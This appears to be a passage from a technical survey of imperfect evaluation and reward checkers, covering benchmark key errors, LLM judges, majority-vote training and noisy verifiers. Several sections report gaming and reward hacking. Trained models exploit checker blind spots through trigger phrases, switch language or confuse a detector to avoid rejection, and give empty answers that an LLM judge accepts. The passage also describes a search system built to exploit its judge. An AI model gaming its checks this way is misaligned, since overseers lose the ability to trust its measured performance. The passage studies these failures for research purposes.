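Most of this rise comes from dividing by fewer questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95.5 right answers. If none of those were on the 86 excluded questions, they would make up 82% of the remaining 116. Excluding the 86 was right if the experts judged them correctly. But nobody checked for flaws in the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got right at least once, so 78.7% isn't its score on a fully cleaned set.

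The selection may also favour GPT-5.6-Sol over other models, because a flawed question that only Claude Fable 5 failed, for example, would still count against Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit, almost level with GPT-5.6-Sol, and 75.7% afterwards, 3 points behind. That difference could also be chance, since only 116 questions remained.

Other evidence also suggests that physics benchmarks contain many flaws. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an incorrect or unphysical key for 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE questions. That is well below the 43% that Ansari and colleagues excluded, but they also counted questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption. Their review of CMT-Benchmark was not limited to failures, and experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped one.

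### What a check of failures can support

Checking apparent model failures first finds defects with less work. About 111 in 1,000 random ImageNet images have wrong labels, compared with about 610 in 1,000 of the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers get wrong. In three physics benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, Ansari and colleagues attributed 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the benchmark or its grader. Stronger models also produce fewer failures to check.

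However, the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong contain only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows a similar limit for programming tasks. An LLM agent compared the description, tests and human fix of every task and flagged 161 tasks. A separate audit of failed attempts flagged 54, including 39 that the first audit had missed. An audit of failures alone would therefore have found about a quarter of the 200 tasks flagged in total. Such an audit is poorly suited to finding a description that gives away the solution, or a change in behaviour that no test covers, because those faults help models pass.

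Rechecking only the failures can prove that a defect exists, show how it causes wrong verdicts, and set a lower limit on the number of faulty items. If the recheck is complete and accurate, it also sets an upper limit on the model's true score. It can't establish the benchmark's error rate or rank models fairly.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules. Xiao and Cai say that the faults they selected don't show how common such faults are, but they could often correct a fault and regrade every response. One scorer for tax questions deleted decimal points before reading the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong, although the answer key was $259,487. Correcting the scorer and regrading all 96 cases raised the scores of three models by more than 80 points each. Regrading every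 response can also catch answers that the old scorer had wrongly passed.

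## Evaluations whose reference came from the outputs

When evaluators recheck only failures, a model's results influence which reference answers get corrected. In some evaluations, the outputs even help supply the reference answers, which causes incorporation bias.

### Search results that nobody judged

To score a search engine, evaluators need to know which documents are relevant to each query. Assessors can't read millions of documents per query, so TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, uses pooling. The organisers collect the top results from the participating systems, and assessors judge only those. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant.

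Even if the assessors make no mistakes, the result favours the systems whose results filled the pool. Suppose a new system returns 20 documents for a query and 12 are relevant, including 4 that no earlier system found. It gets credit for only 8, because those 4 were never in the pool. An older system that also returned 12 relevant documents gets credit for all of them, because its results went into the pool.

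### A search system built like its judge

Judging a pool is expensive, and *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMs as a way to do it with a fraction of the human labour, including where assessors are hard to find. There is good evidence that this can work. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reviews work at Microsoft's Bing, which has reportedly used LLM judgments alongside expert ones since late 2022. When researchers there compared labels with feedback from real searchers, the LLM did substantially better than outside human judges. At TREC 2024, LLM and human judgments also produced correlated rankings of systems, although the human assessors were stricter.

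Clarke and Dietz showed how such a judge can fail. They built a TREC 2024 entry using the same approach that produced the LLM judgments. According to Balog and colleagues, the entry ranked 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging.

Suppose people would call 10 documents relevant to a query, and the LLM judge also picks 10, of which 8 are the same. A system that returns the judge's 10 documents scores 100% by the judge's labels and 80% by the human ones. A system that returns exactly the 10 documents people want scores 80% by the judge's labels. Under those labels, no system can outscore a copy of the judge, and a system loses points where it improves on the judge. The judge's opinions have the same effect here as Model A's answers had in the edited answer key.

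A high correlation between the two rankings doesn't rule this out. Researchers often measure it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Fifty systems make 1,225 pairs. If the only difference between two rankings were that one system moved from 28th to 5th, only 23 pairs would be reversed and tau would still be 0.96. Correlation also tends to be higher when the systems vary widely in quality, since a judge can easily tell a good one from a bad one.

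Clarke and Dietz built their entry to exploit the judge, so it doesn't show how much ordinary entries benefit. Balog and colleagues tested this on data from TREC 2019 and 2020 and found that LLM judges significantly favoured search systems that use LLMs to rank documents. The judges also struggled to detect small but real differences between systems. A preliminary test found no bias against AI-written documents, so the favouritism may arise because the ranker and the judge assess relevance in similar ways, rather than because the judge favours machine-written text. Balog and colleagues also cite other research which found that LLM judges favour text by similar models.

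Balog and colleagues report that opinions among search researchers range from rejecting LLM relevance judgments completely to replacing human assessors with them. The evidence supports using LLM judgments to compare clearly different systems, with regular human checks like Bing's. It doesn't support using LLM judgments alone to decide whether a new LLM-based system is the best available, because the ranker and the judge are most alike in that case and the differences between systems are smallest.

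### An answer key written by a model

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) presents 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers, all generated by an LLM. The questions cover nine fields, from civil engineering to fire science. Seven models answered more than 5,000 of them, and three LLM judges scored each response from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer. GPT-5 had the highest average score at 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30.

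No human expert had verified the answers, and the researchers offer four arguments that the results are sound anyway:

- The benchmark compares models, and errors in the key affect all of them equally.
- The model that wrote the key, the models tested and the judges share no training pipeline.
- On 68.8% of the questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4. If a reference answer had been wrong, at least one of them should have disagreed with it and lost points.
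- Only 1.7% of the questions had scores of 3 or less from these strong models, so at most about 1.7% of the reference answers are hallucinated.

The agreement is evidence against some kinds of error. If GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the key, had made arbitrary mistakes, three good models would rarely have repeated them. The argument fails for mistakes that the models share, such as a misconception common in textbooks and on the web. All three models would then match the wrong answer and score well, and the question would be counted among the 68.8%.

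The 1.7% is therefore the share of questions flagged as suspicious, not an upper bound on the share with wrong reference answers. If the test catches only one wrong reference answer in five, for example, and everything it flags is wrong, the true rate is 8.5%. The test can miss a wrong reference answer even when the models answer correctly, because a correct response that contradicts one line of a long reference answer may still get a 4. About 29% of the questions fall between the two groups, because the three models did not all score high but did not score low enough for the question to be flagged.

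Errors in the key may also affect some models more than others. GPT-5 Mini, the top scorer GPT-5, and one of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, all come from OpenAI, which weakens the claim that the parts are independent. GPT-5 leads by 0.17 points, or about one extra point on every sixth question, and some of that lead could come from its answers resembling the key. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the lead, since the ranking was the same with each of the three judges. But all three were given the same key, so their agreement doesn't show that the key is neutral.

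Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample. Even a small sample would be more informative than the agreement between models. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the error rate would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, whatever mistakes the models share.

### Judges who see an earlier verdict

A grader can also copy an answer even when it has no answer key. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLM judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judges saw only the task, the text and the scoring rules. In another, the researchers also told them that the text was a revision and that an earlier judge had given it a certain score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

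Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when a notice showed them the earlier score. The largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the share of texts it scored 4 or more fell by 22 percentage points. Some of the other drops were tiny, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The notice also included an attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the notice.

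A second experiment used real data. A company's classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three classes of compliance with messaging rules, and people had labelled the same messages. The classifier was right about 219 of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge the other 222. When it could see the classifier's label, the share of mistakes it corrected fell from 21.6% to 11.3%, and the share it repeated rose from 66% to 82%.

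They also planted wrong labels on the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 was right about 167 of these without a planted label, but it switched to the planted label on 17 of those when given one.

These counts show what would happen if someone used GPT-4.1 as the reference standard for the classifier.

| Reference standard | Classifier's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 50% |
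| GPT-4.1, without the classifier's labels | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, with the classifier's labels | 79% to 91% |

The last row gives a range because the researchers never showed GPT-4.1 the classifier's correct labels. The lower figure assumes that seeing them would have made no difference, and the upper figure assumes GPT-4.1 would always have agreed with them. In either case, hiding the labels would remove the incorporation bias but leave measured accuracy 21 points too high, because the two models independently make many of the same mistakes.

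Hiding earlier verdicts from the judge is safer than telling it to ignore them, because the warning does not always work. With the warning, planted labels no longer lowered GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on the messages. But on a summarising task, its scores dropped about as much with the warning as without it, and asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger.

### A judge that helped to find the errors

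Sometimes the grader needs to see what the judge found, because people working alone miss too much. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They split the answers into short sections and had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for errors. The annotators unanimously reported an error in only six of the sections that contained a factual claim.

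An LLM judge, GPT-5, reported many more errors than the annotators did. Measured against the sections on which the annotators agreed, only 2% of the errors it reported counted as real. The researchers then sent 834 disputed sections to medical experts and, separately, to professional fact-checkers. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of these sections, and another 389 were included only because the judge had reported an error that no annotator had. When the reference included the experts' decisions, 90% of the judge's reported errors counted as real, and the figure was the same with the fact-checkers' decisions.

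Much of this jump is probably real. Long answers can hide a wrong phrase among correct ones, and the experts reported a major error in 35% of their first judgments, before they had read anyone's comments. The 2% was low mostly because the annotators had overlooked errors.

The 90% is still likely to be too high, because the experts could revise their first decision after reading comments from the annotators and the judge. Some who had seen no error at first changed their minds. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead an expert.

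The experts also rarely found a section free of errors. They reported errors in 530 of the 592 disputed sections that the judge had flagged (90%) and in 173 of the 242 that it had not (71%). Most of those 242 had been flagged by at least one annotator, so a high rate isn't surprising. But without a group of sections that nobody had flagged, we can't tell how often the experts would report an error in any section they were asked to inspect. When two experts reviewed the same section, their agreement was barely better than chance once the researchers allowed for how often both said "error".

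The estimates of the judge's sensitivity, 71% with the experts and 80% with the fact-checkers, have a different problem. As in discrepant analysis, errors that both the annotators and the judge missed were usually missing from the reference. The method works like pooling, but with reported errors in place of search results.

Cecil and Freedman tested how much the judge benefited from having its own findings in the pool by running GPT-5 again with the same settings, and by running Gemini in its place. Both figures were lower for the new runs, whose findings had not gone into the pool. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because any real error a new run finds outside the pool is marked wrong. The original run's scores are likely to be too high and the new runs' share of real errors too low, so the two together give a better idea of true performance than either alone.

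### Majority vote as the answer key

Some developers use a model's own majority vote as the answer key for its training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this called test-time reinforcement learning. Answers that match the vote earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and each training step uses a new vote.

Training with the majority vote raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The researchers measured accuracy against the true answers, so the vote affected the training but not the scoring. However, *Checking the Checkers* warns that the model may have seen AIME 2024 problems in its original training, which would make it easier to draw out right answers.

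At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the model answers a problem 64 times, giving the same wrong number ten times, the right answer four times, and 50 different wrong answers. The majority answer serves as the key, so the ten are wrongly rewarded and the four wrongly go unrewarded. But the 50 correctly get nothing, so 50 of the 64 rewards (78%) are correct. On problems with a right key, every reward is correct. For the average to be 92%, about 87% of the rewards on problems with a wrong key must have been correct. This is plausible because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

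The 92% makes this check look better than it is. In the example, the check rejects all four right answers and accepts 10 of the 60 wrong ones, which gives a Youden index of −0.17. On that problem, 78% of the rewards from the key are correct, but they still push the model away from the truth. A very weak model can likewise get nearly perfect rewards, because almost everything it writes is wrong and almost nothing matches the key.

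Training can still work overall because the problems with right keys move the model toward right answers, and what it learns on one problem can help with another. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on six problems, one per run, using a related reward based on the model's confidence instead of a vote. The reward mostly went to wrong answers, but in each run the model went from wrong to right on two other problems it hadn't trained on.

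### Why longer runs collapse

The check gets worse as the model's answers become less varied. Here is the same invented problem before and after a long period of training.

| 64 answers to one problem | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong answer | 10 | 58 |
| Right answer | 4 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 50 | 5 |
| Average reward | 16% | 91% |
| Rewards that are correct | 78% | 8% |

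The answer key is the same wrong number throughout. The average reward rises because it measures only how often the model's answers agree with each other. The share of correct rewards falls because few wrong answers still differ from the key, so few are correctly rejected.

He and colleagues show mathematically why the model moves in this direction. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 2, an answer that started at 16.6% would reach 28% after one update, 61% after three and 86% after five. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its share approaches 100%, whether or not it is right. The training therefore strengthens what the model already prefers. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, again with a reward for confidence, its main answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

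Taking more answers per vote solves only part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases in which the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases in which that answer is right but loses the vote by chance. A larger sample makes chance errors less likely, but it also makes the most likely answer more likely to win when that answer is wrong.

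In experiments on about 17,000 maths problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy on separate test problems fell while the measured reward kept rising. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. He and colleagues tried many settings to prevent this, but training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable ones. Training on small sets of problems was safer, which helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw large gains on AIME's few problems.

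Average accuracy can hide the early damage. In a study covered in *Checking the Checkers*, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve but stops finding occasional right answers to the others. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, which can be done without an answer key. These measures can indicate that a vote is unstable, but a stable vote can still be wrong.

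### A proof check on the majority answer

One way to break the loop is to check the majority answer with a method that doesn't depend on its popularity. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each problem eight times, then uses Lean to try to prove that the most common answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, answers that match the majority earn the reward. If it fails, a little reward shifts from the majority answer to the more common of the other answers. This keeps the model learning without reinforcing a majority answer that hasn't been proved.

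They trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks, which also cover programming and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote with proof check | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote alone | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

The proof check, which is the translate-and-prove system mentioned earlier, closed nearly all of the gap between majority voting and true answers despite its mistakes. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are right, and it fails to confirm 12% of right answers. An LLM judge confirmed more right answers but also more wrong ones, and models trained with it scored lower than those trained with the proof check.

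Another result in the paper makes the size of the benefit uncertain. In one variant, Chen and colleagues rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. The three models scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, each lower than with majority voting alone, and the researchers blame the reward for unproved answers. But by their own formula, this variant rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails, just as majority voting does. The differences must come from something else, such as chance variation between training runs or a difference in the set-up. For two of the three models, they are larger than the proof check's advantage over majority voting. That advantage appeared in all three models, so it may well be real, but measuring it would require repeated runs.

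Other outside checks support the same conclusion. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes round after round, and uses an external tool to correct it. *Checking the Checkers* reports another study in which true answers for 20% of the problems were enough to prevent collapse when those problems were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random.

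## Experiments in selecting and training against a weak check

So far in this report, a checker's mistakes have mostly distorted a score. They do more harm when someone uses the checker's verdicts to choose an answer or train a model, because people then use the wrong outputs that pass the check, or the model learns to imitate them.

### Trying again until something passes

A simple way to get more out of a model is to let it try repeatedly and keep the first answer that passes the check. Suppose each attempt is right 5% of the time, and the checker has a false accept rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 40 of the 50 right ones pass, along with 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The first accepted answer is right 40 times out of 135, or about 30% of the time, however many attempts the model gets. More attempts only raise the chance that some answer passes, from 13.5%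 with one attempt to 77% with ten.

False accepts set this ceiling. Removing all of them would raise it from 30% to 100%, while removing every false reject would raise it only to 34%, because rejecting a right answer only means that more attempts are needed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended test suites as the reference standard. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extended tests was larger for weaker models. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The larger share doesn't prove that weak models' mistakes are harder to catch, because weak models also write more wrong programs, and more of these would pass the original tests even if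 each mistake were equally easy to catch.

Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. An invented example with the same checker as before shows why. There are 1,000 easy tasks, where each attempt is right half the time, and 1,000 hard ones, where each attempt is right 5% of the time. Each right answer accepted earns a point, and each wrong answer accepted loses a point.

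| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 145 | 295 |
| 5 | 997 | 468 | 529 |
| Unlimited | 1,185 | 815 | 370 |

The points peak at five attempts. By then, about 95% of the easy tasks have an accepted answer, so further attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where an accepted answer is usually wrong.

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and users can raise the pass mark. If a stricter mark passed only 20% of right answers but just 0.5% of wrong ones, the first accepted answer in the original example would be right 68% of the time instead of 30%, though getting an accepted answer would take about nine times as many attempts. Dorner and colleagues analysed this kind of selection in *ROC-n-reroll*. A ROC curve plots the share of right outputs that pass against the share of wrong ones that pass, at every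 possible pass mark. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the theory is that the strictest end of this curve, where false accepts are close to zero, limits the accuracy that selection can reach. Trials with few attempts can't predict that limit, so a small pilot may be a poor guide to how well a large search will do.

The order of attempts also affects how many of them succeed. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare finishing each task before starting the next with giving every unsolved task one attempt in turn. They prove that, for a large pool of tasks of varying difficulty, taking turns yields more right answers per attempt with any checker whose J is above zero. In the example above, one attempt per task yields 0.22 right answers per attempt, compared with 0.12 for finishing each task before the next. Taking turns doesn't raise the ceiling, because it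 only postpones the hard tasks.

### Why random errors slow learning

Most of the training experiments here use a method called GRPO or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

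*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates how random errors affect this process. Errors are random if the checker is equally likely to reject any right answer, and equally likely to accept any wrong one. If it rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The gap between them is 0.7, which is J, and subtracting the group average doesn't change it. A perfect checker would give a gap of 1, so the push towards right answers is about 70% as strong.

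Dividing by the standard deviation changes that figure as the model improves. When half the answers are right, it stays at about 70%. When 95% are right, the push is only about 36% as strong as with a perfect checker, because a perfect checker's rewards hardly vary, while false rejects keep this checker's rewards varied. Random errors therefore slow training most near the end.

In this theory, the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not the level it eventually reaches. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial errors, averaging five runs for each setting. The model solved about 13% of the test problems before training.

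| False accepts | False rejects | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show that the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

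The formula suggests why the two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results. At the start, when about 87% of answers were wrong, the checker with only false rejects rewarded about 4% of answers, all of them right, while the checker with only false accepts rewarded about 74%, most of them wrong. According to the formula, the push towards right answers was more than twice as strong with the first checker.

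### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever an output has a certain property, and training can change how often a model's outputs have that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the exact checker and trained two models for 500 steps.

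| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| A random half of right answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Answers within 10% of the right number pass | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing a harmless word passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing a word tied to a bad habit passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

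The models began at 20.6% and 16.2%. Egashira and colleagues describe random errors as a delay, which fits Qwen3-1.7B well but OLMo3-7B less well, since random false rejects left OLMo3-7B 13.5 points below the clean run. More training might have closed that gap, but a developer with a fixed budget would have ended up with a worse model.

When the check accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning a reward by about step 50. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, none is above average, so training has nothing to reinforce. The models kept most of what they had learned but stopped improving.

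The last row shows a collapse. Suppose ordinary working gives the right answer 20% of the time, but in 5% of its answers the model follows a habit that always gives a wrong answer and always passes. Out of 100 answers, 19 are right, and 5 of the 81 wrong ones pass. The checker rejects no right answers, so J is 0.94, and an audit at this point would make the checker look excellent. But the habit is rewarded every time and ordinary working only one time in five, so training favours the habit until the model does little else. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

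Egashira and colleagues then tried about 60 short phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how often the model used the phrase before training, and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases found in worse answers led to collapse. Phrases found in better answers tended to make the model's accuracy level off too early. Rare phrases found in worse answers faded and did no harm.

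The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the models trained against it. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above the correct number, or only below it, fewer wrong answers passed than when they accepted near misses on both sides, but the trained models were worse. A one-sided error probably teaches a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

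Models can also learn to avoid false rejects. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to confuse the language detector. Both models still learned to do the sums, but they did so later.

These were artificial errors on one task, but similar things happen with real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which five of ten training runs against an LLM judge collapsed on maths problems. In most of the collapsed runs, the model ended up giving empty answers, which the judge accepted.

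### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and flipped test results at random. In the main experiment, a flip reversed every result for a group of answers, and they drew new flips each time a task came up.

The model's average score was 89.0 without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. For flip rates up to 30%, the intervals are wider than the differences. At 20%, for example, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

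The small losses make sense because, in GRPO, reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses the training signal from that group. If this happens to 30% of groups, the average signal is 0.7 − 0.3, or 40% as strong as without errors, and still points in the right direction. Flipping the results of individual answers can instead scramble the ranking within a group. With 10% of individual results flipped, Qwen3 8B finished training at 86.3 and GLM4 9B at 83.5, compared with 88.4 for both without errors. Plesner and colleagues ran each of these settings only once or twice.

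Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted the test results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the model's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the score peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the result with the smaller judge suggests that "good enough" applies to random flips and not to every real checker. They acknowledge that their random flips don't represent persistent blind spots.

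Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested persistent errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and replaced some of the answer keys with wrong answers that the same model had given. About 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in earlier research were right, and Zhu and Kang removed them. With those keys included, earlier researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on supposedly wrong keys did nearly as well as one trained on correct keys. After the removal, wrong keys lowered the average score by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them. With every key wrong, training did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

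Random flips and wrong keys affect individual questions differently, even when the overall error rate is the same. If 10% of results flip at random, J is 0.8 on every question. If 10% of keys are wrong, J is 1 on the other 90% of questions and slightly negative on those 10%, as it is when a wrong majority vote serves as the key. Random flips largely average out when the model sees a question repeatedly, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer each time, and here it was an answer the model already tended to give. On average, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones.

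*Checking the Checkers* reconciles the papers in the same way, by the type of error. The measured results also differ less than the titles do. At an error rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5. At 50%, random flips leave almost no useful signal, whereas the training methods Zhu and Kang tried with 50% wrong keys ended only 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on correct keys. These comparisons are rough because the models, tasks and measures differ, but they don't show that persistent errors are worse at every rate.

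Zhu and Kang's strongest evidence comes from errors that people made. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples (a high rate, 62%) sampled from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

### Training on thin tests

Small test suites also make persistent errors, since they pass the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training and preregistered the main analyses. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks under two conditions, with five runs each. Rewards came from the original tests in one condition (about 3 per task) and from the extended tests in the other (about 105 per task).

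Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. During training, 2,821 programs earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and found that 47.6% were really wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions, or time and memory limits. Under the first set of rules, the share was 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extended tests. In two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

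This also affects Stroebl and colleagues' results on MBPP, because they assumed that programs failing the extended tests were wrong. Repeated sampling on MBPP probably has higher true ceilings than they reported.

The version trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the version trained on the extended tests. On 292 separate tasks, both graded with the extended tests, it scored 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval runs from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 ahead, well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Grading with the extended tests should, if anything, have favoured the version trained on them. The thinner original tests therefore inflated the training reward without making the model measurably worse.

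The false accepts were concentrated in a few tasks. On the 77 tasks where Zhang had found false accepts before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. But the models didn't learn to exploit the gaps. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests didn't grow, even when Zhang trained the two other models for 800 steps instead of 400. The untrained models already made the same mistakes.

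These errors may have done so little harm for two reasons. First, a thin test suite usually still passes the right program, unlike a wrong answer key, so a right program gets at least as much reward as a wrong one. Second, a mistake that gets past the tests for one task rarely helps with another, unlike the triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, so the model has no single habit to learn. Both explanations fit the data, but Zhang's experiment doesn't test them separately.

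The result is limited to short programs and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might find a shortcut that these models could not. The experiment also found weak evidence of harm where the tests were thin. On separate tasks with this fault, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other version, but the difference was reversed in one of the two other models.

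### How narrow the evidence is

*Checking the Checkers* covers 58 studies published up to September 2026. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run.

The reliance on Qwen matters because other models can react very differently to the same errors. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. That study's training set-up may explain part of the loss, but the effects of random errors clearly aren't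 always mild.

Some Qwen results may not measure learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but if random rewards raise a model's score on a benchmark, a gain on that benchmark from training with a weak checker is poor evidence that the checker was good enough.

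The survey found no training studies on checkers for AI agents that carry out long tasks. For those checkers, there were only audits.

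## Correcting for a weak or uneven check

Suppose an auditor who never makes mistakes can review only 200 of 1,000 outputs. The simplest way to correct the score is to review a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures. The earlier checker passed 520 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and failed 480, 120 of them right. If the auditor reviews 100 from each group, they will find about 8 wrong outputs among the passes and about 25 right ones among the failures.

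Each audited pass stands for 5.2 outputs and each audited failure for 4.8. The 92 audited passes that were right therefore represent about 478 right outputs, and the 25 audited failures that were right represent 120. Together they give an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The true rate is also 60%.

The weights matter more when the auditor samples the two groups at different rates. If the auditor sampled 50 passes and 150 failures, only about 84 of the 200 outputs would be right, or 42%. But each pass would stand for 10.4 outputs and each failure for 3.2, so the weighted share would again be 60%.

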